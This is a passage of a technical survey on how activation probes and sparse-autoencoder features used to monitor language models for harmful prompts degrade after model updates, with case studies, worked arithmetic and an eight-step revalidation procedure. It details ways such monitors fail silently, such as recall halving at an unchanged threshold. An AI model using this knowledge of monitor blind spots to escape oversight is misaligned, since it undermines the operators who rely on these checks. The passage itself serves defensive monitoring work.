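A frozen probe can fail because the new model no longer represents the property, or because it represents the property in a different direction. To distinguish the two, Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. At that rate, if an update lowered a probe's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.85, a new probe would reach about 0.948.

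Most of the information had therefore moved, as in the toy successor model whose first and third coordinates changed places. An operator can refit or realign a probe if the signal has moved, but would need a different signal if it had disappeared. The evidence is a median over 42 cells, so the information may still have been lost in a few of them.

Two further checks suggest that the result holds across adapters and kinds of monitor. Three safety adapters trained from different random seeds gave median AUROC changes within 0.024 of one another. In the 12 cells where Duan compared the two kinds of probe, those on the model's answers lost 0.082 of AUROC and those on its prompts lost 0.030, so an operator who monitors answers shouldn't rely on a check of the prompt monitor.

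### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan also tried to predict the change in AUROC before running the updated model. The predictors used the type of update, the property and layer, the probe's accuracy on the original model, and measures of its geometry, such as the distance between the average activations of the two classes. Duan compared these predictors with a lookup table of average losses in similar cells.

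Each test withheld one group of results from training and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Group withheld | Best lookup table | Best trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One property | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |

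The gain exceeded 0.05, the margin Duan had set in advance, in three of the four tests. The comparison slightly favors the trained predictors because it compares the best of several predictors and sets of inputs with the best of eight tables. The gain was smallest when the predictor had to work on a new model, which is the situation most operators face. The study included only two models, so the predictor could learn little about how models differ.

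When there was time to recheck only 30% of the cells, picking them by predicted risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the other selection methods. This could help a company that hosts thousands of customers' fine-tuned models. An operator with one model and a few probes can rescore the stored prompts, which takes little compute and measures the change instead of predicting it. The predictor also forecasts only changes in AUROC, and a frozen threshold can fail even when AUROC hardly changes.

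### Error rates at the old threshold

Duan reported recall at a 1% FPR, but not the FPR that the old threshold gave on the updated models. Shire and Kim (2026) measured that FPR in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, using 16 pairs of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each pair was a model and its successor, such as a base model and the chat model made from it.

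For each pair of models, they trained probes for harmful prompts on the older model and set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then applied the same probes and threshold to the newer model. To reduce sampling error, they averaged the results over 1,000 different splits of the benign prompts, using one part of each split to set the threshold and the other to test it. They tested two pairs on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases.

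The FPR at least doubled in ten cases and fell to half or less in one:

| Update | FPR after ÷ before, 1% threshold | Same, 5% threshold | Recall at the 1% threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to Instruct (Aegis 2.0 prompts) | 17.4 | 5.2 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Same update (WildGuardMix prompts) | 9.5 | 3.5 | 71% → 89% | 0.970 → 0.967 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 3.0 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
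| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 3.7 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 1.8 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to Instruct | 3.1 | 2.1 | 38% → 57% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B, base to Instruct (Aegis 2.0 prompts) | 2.4 | 1.8 | 42% → 54% | 0.916 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 1.6 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
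| Llama-3.1-8B, base to Instruct | 2.2 | 1.8 | 41% → 54% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B, base to Instruct (WildGuardMix prompts) | 2.1 | 1.6 | 70% → 80% | 0.969 → 0.974 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.11 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio of 17.4 is an average over the 1,000 divisions, so it differs slightly from the ratio of those two averages. For a service with a million benign requests a day, false flags would rise from about 10,000 a day to 150,000. AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 cases, and none of the probes was stale by Duan's limits.

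The ten cases with more false alarms also had higher recall, so those probes flagged more inputs, both correctly and incorrectly. The case in the last row is more dangerous, because recall halved and the only visible sign would have been fewer flags, which an operator could easily take for good news. This is a single case, though, so it doesn't show how often updates have this effect.

In the other seven cases, the ratio stayed between 0.78 and 1.58. Four of these seven were later steps in post-training, where developers further trained a model they had already fine-tuned. The count of ten also depends on the limits used. Shire and Kim chose 2 and 0.5 after seeing their first results, and in four of the ten cases the range of ratios over the different divisions included 2.

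A looser threshold does not avoid the problem. Every ratio in the table is less extreme at 5% than at 1%, but more prompts are involved. In a separate test on seven pairs, Shire and Kim checked whether a threshold missed its target on the new model by more than it had already missed on the old model because of sampling error. It clearly did in two pairs at 1% and in six at 5%. A threshold set for 5% starts with less sampling error, but that does not account for the difference, and Shire and Kim offer no other explanation.

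### What the counts cannot separate

Eight of the ten increases came from the first phase of the study and two from the second, with nine cases in each. The phases differed in more than the type of update, so this gap does not show that turning a base model into a chat model is risky and that updating an existing chat model is fairly safe. In the first phase, all the models read plain text, including chat models that are normally given markers around each message. In the second, the chat models received their usual templates, and the probe averaged only over the user's words. The phases also used different datasets, and only the second used a rule fixed in advance to choose its pairs.

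Some updates changed the input as well as the weights. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a default system message that its predecessor lacks, and OLMo-2's base model received plain text while its successor received text in a chat template. These were the only two updates in the second phase where the FPR at least doubled, and the input changes may have caused part of the increase.

The result can depend on the pooling rule. Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that read only the last position of the formatted prompt. The Llama update, which had more than doubled the FPR with the original probes, now cut it to half or less, and the OLMo-2 update stayed within the limits. The new probes also used newly selected layers, so pooling may not explain the whole reversal. Still, an operator can't assume that an update will affect their probe the way it affected someone else's.

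Changing the hardware, by contrast, had almost no effect on false-positive rates. Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral-7B v0.1 weights on two generations of Nvidia processor, the V100 and the A100. The activations were exactly equal at only one of the 17 layers they compared, yet the ratio of false-positive rates stayed between 0.9995 and 1.0029 at all 17. A check that requires identical activations would therefore raise an alarm over a change that affects almost no decisions. The comparison covered only one model on two processors, so a quick test is still worthwhile on new hardware.

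### Fine-tuning data and benign prompts that sound harmful

To control what an update contained, Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 with LoRA. They trained one adapter on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and another on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. After 25 training steps, the FPR at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with Alpaca and 21 times with the safety data. More training did not raise the error above its 25-step level with either dataset. A short fine-tune therefore needs checking as much as a long one, though these results come from only one training run per dataset.

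The geometry of the probe explains much of the difference. If an update moves the average benign activation by a vector d, the average score changes by

w · d = ‖w‖ × ‖d‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the shift and the probe's direction. At the layer the probe used, the Alpaca shift after 25 steps had a length of 28.9 (in standard deviations of the activations) and a cosine of −0.0013, which gives −0.04 for every unit of ‖w‖. The safety adapter's shift had a length of 51.2 and a cosine of 0.041, which gives 2.1. Both shifts are almost perpendicular to the probe, but the second is long enough for a small component along w to change many decisions. Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training moving benign prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful, though they have not shown that this is the cause.

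An update can also raise the FPR much more on safe prompts that sound dangerous than on ordinary ones. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the probe's FPR rose by a factor of 1.17 on ordinary benign prompts and 2.18 on the safe prompts in XSTest. At one layer, the update from Mistral base to Instruct increased the share of those XSTest prompts that the probe flagged from 5% to 48%. A reference set of only everyday requests would not have revealed the problem in Phi.

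### Why ranking can hold while the error rates move

Suppose benign scores on the old model follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. After an update, the scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.1. The old threshold is now (2.33 − 0.5) / 1.1 = 1.66 standard deviations above the mean, so it flags about 4.8% of benign prompts.

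Suppose harmful prompts had a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the update changes every score s to 0.5 + 1.1s. Their mean rises to 3.8, and recall rises from 75% to 91%. But multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant never changes the order of the scores, so AUROC stays at 0.983.

An update that shifts scores in the other direction causes the more dangerous failure. If every score s becomes −0.5 + 0.9s, the FPR falls to 0.08% and recall falls to 44%, while the AUROC again stays the same.

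An upward shift multiplies the FPR more at stricter thresholds. In the example, a threshold set for a 5% FPR would flag 14.9% of benign prompts, about three times its target, and one set for 0.1% would flag 0.93%, about nine times. Real scores don't follow a normal curve exactly, but the measured ratios at 1% and 5% show the same pattern.

Shire and Kim tested how much of the change in FPR this simple account explains. They took the benign prompts' old scores, shifted and stretched them to match the new mean and standard deviation, and counted how many exceeded the threshold. In the second phase, they wrote down their predictions and then tested seven layers for each pair, 63 in all. The calculated change in FPR was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5% of these layers. Many of them had barely changed, so the calculation could easily be right. Among the 22 that had moved, the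 share was 77%, or 41% if the calculation ignored the change in standard deviation. The calculation explains the change but doesn't forecast it, because it uses the new scores of the same prompts whose FPR it calculates.

An update can also change how the probe ranks prompts. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) compares this with a uniform shift in scores, using artificial data. The shift left AUROC unchanged but reduced accuracy at the fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. A new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift. When the signal became weaker relative to the noise, AUROC fell by up to 0.13, and a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the lost accuracy.

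To distinguish these cases, Varshney recommends a regression of the new scores on the old ones:

new score = a + c × old score + error

In the example above, a would be 0.5, c would be 1.1 and the error would be zero. If the points scatter widely around the line, the update has reordered the prompts, and changing the threshold can't restore their original order.

### Which check to run

The arithmetic suggests a check that needs only stored benign prompts. Shire and Kim call it the estimated-rate check. The operator scores the prompts on both models, takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each set of scores, and calculates

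G = Q((T − μ_new) / σ_new) / Q((T − μ_old) / σ_old)

Here T is the frozen threshold and Q(z) is the share of a normal curve more than z standard deviations above its mean. With the numbers from the example, G = Q(1.66) / Q(2.33) = 4.8% / 1% = 4.8. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. The paper averages G over five versions of the probe.

To compare it with other checks, Shire and Kim used 156 layers from the first phase and called a layer damaged if its FPR had at least doubled or at least halved. About two-thirds were damaged. The first three checks in the table used stored benign prompts that were separate from those used to decide whether a layer was damaged.

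| Check | Damaged layers flagged | Undamaged layers cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate (G) | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of flags at the old threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or more, or below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |

The AUROC rule missed almost all the damaged layers because most of them still ranked prompts well. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test responds to a shift anywhere in the distribution, so it raised false alarms for nearly half of the layers whose FPR had stayed within the limits. Average thresholded confidence, which normally estimates a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data from how confident its scores are, cleared more undamaged layers than G did but flagged only 47.9% of the damaged ones.

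G and the direct count performed about equally well, but they have different weaknesses. With 1,000 prompts and a true FPR of 1%, the count is based on about ten flags and has a relative standard error of 32%. An estimate from the mean and standard deviation uses all 1,000 scores, and its error is about 16% if they follow a normal curve. If the upper tail is not normal, the estimate can be wrong no matter how many prompts are used. On the Qwen2.5 base-to-Instruct update, G flagged an average of only one of the roughly three damaged layers. Both figures come from the same scores, so the operator can calculate both and look more closely if they disagree.

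These percentages have no margins of error, and many of the 156 layers come from the same models, so the layers provide much less evidence than 156 independent updates would. The check also did well in the LoRA tests, flagging 95.9% of damaged layers and clearing 98.8% of the others, but the models were again all of one type and size.

A frozen probe's false positive rate can rise after an update even when the two models' activations are very similar. One common measure of similarity, centred kernel alignment, is 1 when two models arrange the same prompts in the same way. For the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, it was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the false positive rate more than tripled at the layer the probe used.

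Another option is to recompute the direction from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one in the new model, and measure its cosine with the old direction. This number means little without knowing how much the estimate varies on one unchanged model. Suppose an engineer has n prompts per class, splits them into two halves and estimates the direction from each half. Varshney gives the expected cosine between the two estimates as approximately

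1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ² / d

Here d is the number of coordinates in an activation, and ρ is the distance between the class averages divided by the typical standard deviation of one coordinate. For one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with n = 256, d = 1,536 and ρ = 61.3, κ is about 627 and the expected cosine is 0.994. So on a similar model and sample, sampling error alone could produce a cosine of 0.994 between two versions.

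Varshney applied this to simulated quantisation of the same model, with 89 prompts per class. At 8 bits, the cosine with the original direction was 0.9999, and the test found no movement. At 4 bits, it was 0.965, lower than the 0.980 between directions from two halves of the prompts on the quantised model, so the direction had turned. The operator still would not know from this whether the monitor had become worse. A turn of more than 30° left AUROC almost unchanged in the distilled models that Tsatsos tested, and false alarms tripled in Shire and Kim's Llama update even though the activations were nearly identical. The operator can only measure the effect on the monitor by running the frozen probe on the updated model and comparing its scores with the frozen threshold.

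### A revalidation procedure

The operator should complete the first seven steps before the new model receives live traffic.

1. List everything that changes: weights, number format, tokeniser, chat template, default system message and serving software. If the new activations have a different length, as when Gemma 3 replaces Gemma 2, the old probe cannot read them and the operator needs a new one. If several things change at once, test them separately where possible.

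2. Decide how large a change is acceptable. A factor of 2 is a research convention, and a team whose reviewers are already busy may be unable to handle even a 20% rise in flags. Smaller limits require more prompts, because a 20% rise in a 1% FPR is only two extra flags per 1,000.

3. Score the stored benign prompts on the new production setup, with the old probe, layer, pooling rule and threshold. These prompts should come from the traffic the threshold was meant for. Also rescore them on the old setup, to confirm that it still reproduces its stored scores.

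4. Count the flags on both models and calculate G. Suppose the old model's scores flagged 10 of 1,000 prompts and the new model's flag 21, with 12 prompts newly flagged and one no longer flagged. If the update had no overall effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and the chance of at least 12 out of 13 going upwards is 14/8,192, or about 0.2%. The rise is therefore very unlikely to be chance, although its exact size remains uncertain.

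5. Repeat the count for benign prompts that sound harmful, and for each important language or customer group. An overall rate can stay the same while one of these groups gets twice as many false alarms.

6. Score the stored attacks and calculate recall at the old threshold for each kind of attack, along with AUROC. This step needs no new labels, but it cannot be skipped, since a check on benign prompts alone would miss an update that lowered only the scores of attacks. A monitor that reads answers needs the same tests on stored answers.

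7. If any result is outside the limits, plot the new scores against the old ones and fit the regression line, separately for benign prompts and attacks. If both groups lie close to one line, a new threshold will probably be enough. Wide scatter or two different lines, especially with a lower AUROC, suggest that the operator will have to realign or refit the probe. Run steps 3 to 6 again after any repair.

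8. When the new model goes live, replace the old drift baselines and increase the random audit for the first few weeks. Stored prompts can only reveal changes in the kinds of request they contain, and users may start asking a new model for different things.

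## Tracking sparse-autoencoder features across model versions

A monitor that reads SAE features can go out of date in two ways that a probe on raw activations cannot. An SAE learns its dictionary from one model's activations, and that dictionary may describe an updated model's activations badly. Each feature also has a label, such as "attempts to get round restrictions", which a person or a language model wrote after reading passages where the feature fired. An update can make the feature fire on different passages while the label stays the same.

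An SAE's encoder computes the strength of each feature in an activation, and its decoder reconstructs the activation from those strengths. To compare two versions of a model, an operator can freeze the encoder and decoder, run the same stored text through each version and apply the SAE to both sets of activations.

### What to measure

| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Firing rate of a feature | share of tokens on which its strength is above zero |
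| Mean strength when active | average strength over those tokens only |
| Mean drift of a feature | average size of the change in its strength, token by token, on the same text |
| Unexplained variance of the dictionary | total squared distance between activations and their reconstructions, divided by total squared distance between activations and their mean |
| Share of dead features | share of the dictionary that never fires on a large sample |

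The definition of mean drift comes from Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*. They use it during fine-tuning, to limit how far a model that is learning new tasks can change the features that earlier tasks need. For feature i,

dᵢ = average over tokens of |fᵢ(new model) − fᵢ(old model)|

where fᵢ is the feature's strength. The team leaves out padding and the markers of the chat template.

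Suppose a feature had strengths (0, 0, 4, 2, 0) on five tokens in the old model. The table shows three possible results in the new one.

| New strengths | Firing rate | Mean strength when active | Mean drift | Correlation with old strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 2, 0) | 40% → 40% | 3 → 3 | 1.6 | −0.25 |
| (0, 0, 2, 1, 0) | 40% → 40% | 3 → 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| (1, 1, 4, 2, 1) | 40% → 100% | 3 → 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.99 |

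In the top row, the mean drift is (4 + 0 + 4 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 1.6. The feature now fires on a different token, but its firing rate and mean strength have not changed, so a chart of live traffic might not show the change. The drift is the same in the other two rows, but the feature that has become weaker leads to missed cases, while the one that fires faintly on everything may cause false alarms.

Mean drift is tiny for a rare feature, even if it stops firing. If a feature fires with strength 5 on one token in 1,000 and then stops, its mean drift is only 0.005. Dividing by its old average strength over all tokens, also 0.005, gives a relative drift of 100%. The count of dead features also depends on the sample, because a rare feature may happen not to fire in it. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 on average has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of 100,000 tokens.

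A strength of zero also doesn't show how close a feature is to firing. In many SAEs, the encoder computes a weighted sum and sets it to zero if it falls below a learned threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the sum rises from −5 to 0.9, the strength stays at zero, so the drift is zero, but a slight increase would make the feature fire. For this reason, when Ning and colleagues store data from earlier tasks, they limit changes in the sum before the threshold is applied. An operator can store the same sums for the few features a monitor uses.

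Almost any fine-tuning will produce some drift, so the operator needs a baseline. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a matched fine-tune on benign data. Kaplan tracked directions for traits such as power-seeking, not SAE features, in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In Qwen, training on data that was 25% harmful raised the power-seeking reading by 8.8 units compared with training on harmless data. But two training runs on fully harmful data that differed only in random seed were 6.8 units apart, so a single 8.8-unit rise is weak evidence of a real change.

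### What fine-tuning changes

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. Each task had 2,000 training examples, except tool calling, which had 50. Chopra then applied SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, Google's public collection for the Gemma 3 models, to the activations from before and after training.

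The table gives the average cosine similarity between the two versions at the end of training for the largest SAE, which has 262,144 features. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way.

| Task | Raw activations, layer 7 | Raw activations, layer 22 | SAE features, layer 7 | SAE features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
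| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the stable raw activations hide a large change in meaning. But two vectors of equal length with a raw cosine of 0.96 still differ by 28% of their length. Activations also often share a large common component, which keeps the cosine high. If the common part has length 10 and the part specific to each token has length 2, replacing the specific part with a perpendicular one of the same length still leaves a cosine of 100/104, or 0.96. The thresholds in an SAE can also amplify small changes by turning features on or off. Chopra did not test how far random changes of the same size would lower the SAE cosine, so the gap between the raw and SAE cosines is hard to interpret.

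To find out which features moved, he computed the main directions in which fine-tuning had shifted the activations, pushed the old model's activations along each one, and recorded which features turned on or off. For the directions that flipped unusually many features, he looked up the labels of the ten most affected and had a language model sort them into groups. At layer 22, features for computer code made up 40% of the flipped features for MultiNLI and 25% for GSM8K, although neither task involves programming. But with ten features per direction, 40% is only four features. The results also vary with the size of the SAE. For tool calling at layer 22, features that seemed unrelated to any skill of a chat assistant made up 42.5% with the smallest SAE and 12% with the largest.

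Chopra also argues that safety training acts unusually early in the network, because it flipped 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But Chopra selected ten features per direction, with three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so the totals reflect the number of directions. The cosines at layer 7 show no larger change for safety training than for mathematics.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also found that fine-tuning changes a minority of features. Across four models, only 7% to 27% of SAE features changed strength, and a few of them accounted for most of the change. Some groups of features grew stronger, such as those named for jailbreaks and sarcasm, but these names are reliable only if the features' old labels still fit.

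*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found a similar concentration after fine-tuning on mathematics. Zeroing the most-changed features quickly reduced the model's mathematics performance, while zeroing random features did not. An average over the whole dictionary can therefore show little drift even when the features that matter have changed a lot. It makes more sense to check the monitor's own features one by one and rank the rest by relative drift, correcting for testing thousands at once.

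### Real changes and misreadings

Because the SAE is frozen, any change in its features means the model's activations have changed. Chopra writes that every such change reflects a real change in the model, but the SAE was trained on the old model's activations and may represent the new ones inaccurately.

The toy dictionary from earlier, with directions (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), shows how. Suppose the encoder computes the first feature's strength as x₁ − x₂ + x₃ and the second's as x₂. The x₃ term had no effect during the SAE's training because the old model's third coordinate was always zero. The activation (3, 1, 0) gives strengths of 2 and 1, which reconstruct it exactly. The table shows two possible updates.

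| New activation | Feature strengths | Reconstruction | Squared error ÷ squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 4 and 1 | (5, 1, 0) | 0 |
| (3, 1, 2) | 4 and 1 | (5, 1, 0) | 8/14 = 57% |

In both cases the first feature doubles. With (5, 1, 0) the model has more of that feature, but with (3, 1, 2) it has something new in the third coordinate, which the encoder wrongly registers as the first feature. Only the reconstruction error distinguishes the two cases. Chopra did not measure it, so we can't tell from his results how much of the fall in cosine came from this encoder error.

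In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models of 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, then applied them to the chat versions. Switching from ordinary text to chat conversations, with the base model unchanged, raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Also switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. An operator who compares the old model on old traffic with the new model on new traffic would therefore blame the update for an increase that came mostly from the change in text.

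The team then looked at tokens whose activations had changed most, with a cosine below 0.9 between the two models. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On them, the researchers calculated two ratios:

- the SAE's squared error on the chat activation, divided by the squared difference between the chat and base activations
- the number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either

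The feature overlap, meaning the shared features divided by all features active in either model, was between 0.1 and 0.5. The SAEs use 100 features per token, so about 18 to 67 stayed the same. A low overlap could mean that the SAE represents the chat model poorly, but the error ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE captured some of what was new in that model. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire and creates few new ones.

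The evidence supports that on average, but it doesn't rule out misreading. An error ratio of 0.7 means the SAE's error was 70% as large as the whole difference between the models. The overall rise in unexplained variance was low, but the team measured it over all tokens, not just the ones that had changed most. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports the same two kinds of measure for models that match images with text. An old SAE left at most 25% of the fine-tuned activations' variance unexplained, and the fine-tuned model mainly gave existing features different weights.

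A low error also doesn't prove that a feature has kept its meaning. The toy dictionary perfectly reconstructs any activation with x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0 and a third coordinate of zero, even if the new model uses that activation for a concept the old model lacked. So a large rise in error is a reason to distrust the features, but a small rise means only that they are worth examining further. The operator should compare the new model's error with the old model's on the prompts where the monitor's features changed most.

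Some SAEs fit badly from the start. Ning and colleagues found that public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct explained only about 57% of the variance on their data. They trained a new SAE that explained about 90%.

### Damage from quantisation

Quantisation gives a cleaner test, because it isn't meant to teach the model anything. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B to between 4 and 8 bits. For each feature that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens, Duan calculated the correlation between its strengths before and after rounding. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9 and was "damaged" if it was below 0.5.

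Developers often judge a quantised model by its perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts text, so lower is better.

| Bits | Pythia: change in perplexity | Pythia: features that survived | Gemma: change in perplexity | Gemma: features that survived | Gemma: features damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
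| 5 | +71% | 38.0% | +18% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +371% | 14.5% | +46% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

Quantising Gemma to 7 bits improved its perplexity, even though nearly a fifth of its features fell below the survival limit. When Duan gave the model more context for each prediction, perplexity also improved at 6 bits, where only half the features survived. The unquantised Gemma had a perplexity of 459 in the main test and 46 with more context. Both are high for such a model, so the improvements may not carry over to normal use. The loss of features doesn't depend on the perplexity test.

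Whether a feature counts as surviving depends on the limit. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80% of features survived with a limit of 0.8 and 44% with a limit of 0.95. Most features that failed had become noisier but still followed their old pattern, and Duan did not test whether the change would affect a monitor. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, quantisation hardly reduced the AUROC of frozen probes. The two results are compatible because a probe adds up thousands of coordinates, so rounding errors partly cancel, and a noisier score can still separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

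Duan's results can help an operator choose features that are likely to last. When Gemma was rounded to 6 bits, only 5% of features in the lowest quarter by peak strength survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. Features that fired rarely were no more fragile than others once Duan accounted for their strength. Removing small weights (pruning) damaged largely the same features as rounding. These tests used simple rounding, two small models and one main layer in each, so the percentages may differ for the more careful methods that services use.

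### Labels that no longer fit

Galichin and colleagues' study of refusals shows how a label can become outdated. They ranked SAE features in the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B by how much more strongly each one fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Only five of the top 64 features were the same in both versions. Experiments that altered the chat model's activations suggested that its features help produce refusals.

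The label of a feature new to the list would describe what it fired on in the base model and might not mention harmful requests, so an operator who searched the old labels for "harmful" could miss it. Some of the difference between the lists may come from the prompt format, because the team read the last token of the chat template in one model and a line break in the other. The old dictionary also captured only part of the change. The best combination of the 64 chat features had a cosine of 0.51 with the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in the chat model.

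An operator can test labels directly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used detection scoring. A language model receives a feature's label, 100 passages on which the feature fired and 100 on which it did not, and has to tell them apart. The labels in their study scored 0.72 out of 1 on average.

To check whether a feature's old label is stale, the operator can score it on passages from the old model and again on passages from the new one. If the score is the share of correct answers, a score from 200 passages has a standard error of about 0.03, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a fall from 0.72 to 0.60. If the label scored poorly on the old model, its score cannot fall much, so a person needs to read the passages. The score does not measure how strongly the feature fires, but the numerical measures do.

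### Why a new dictionary breaks continuity

If the old SAE no longer fits, the operator can train another on the new model's activations. But an SAE's features have no natural order, so feature 5,000 in the new dictionary is unrelated to feature 5,000 in the old one. The labels, thresholds and charts made for the old features therefore don't carry over to the new features with the same numbers. The new dictionary may also lack the feature the monitor used.

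SAE features can differ between training runs even when the model hasn't changed. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights. They paired the features to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both methods gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. The shared fraction was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M, and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

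Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Many of these features had clear, accurate labels, so a sensible label does not show that a feature will appear in another SAE. Larger dictionaries shared fewer features, while longer training and an older SAE design increased the overlap. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses SAEs to compare language models, also found that results varied between training runs, and that the starting weights affected them more than the order of the data did.

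Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the model was small, and a match required only similar decoder directions. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to punctuation or word fragments. Removing the unstable features hardly affected the reconstruction.

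The unstable features still covered much the same region of activation space in every run. In three dimensions, for example, one dictionary might use the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Either set can describe every activation perfectly, but no direction in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none counts as a match. A monitor that combines many features from such a region should therefore be easier to rebuild than one that relies on a single feature.

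An operator therefore can't judge a new dictionary by its reconstruction error alone. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that SAEs trained on different amounts of data can perform similarly without learning the same features.

### Matching old features to new ones

**Decoder similarity** is the simplest method. For each old feature, the operator finds the new feature whose dictionary direction has the highest cosine similarity to it, and accepts the match if the similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.7. Requiring one-to-one matches made almost no difference in Gerasimov and colleagues' tests. The method needs no text, but the coordinates must mean the same thing in both models, which is plausible after light fine-tuning but not for a model trained from scratch. The method also fails when a larger dictionary splits a broad feature into several specific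 ones, each only moderately similar to the original.

Published results may also overstate how well features match. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's researchers that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, which probably made features from different layers easier to match. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter test, checking whether editing the matched feature has the same effect on the model's output as editing the original.

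**Co-activation** matches features by when and how strongly they fire. The operator runs the same text through both models, each with its own dictionary, and correlates every old feature's activations with every new feature's. This works even if the models have different coordinates, but if their tokenisers differ, the operator must align the tokens first. Two dictionaries of 16,384 features have 268 million pairs, so some will correlate by chance. Chance matches are more likely among rare features, because a feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire only about 50 times in half a million tokens. The choice of text can also create false matches. If every mention of explosives in the sample is part of a harmful request, a feature for explosives will seem to match one for harmful requests. Including benign prompts that sound harmful helps to separate them.

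**Crosscoders** avoid matching by learning one dictionary for both models at once. Each feature has a single strength, computed from the two models' activations together, and a separate direction for each model:

old activation ≈ sum of strength × old direction
new activation ≈ sum of strength × new direction

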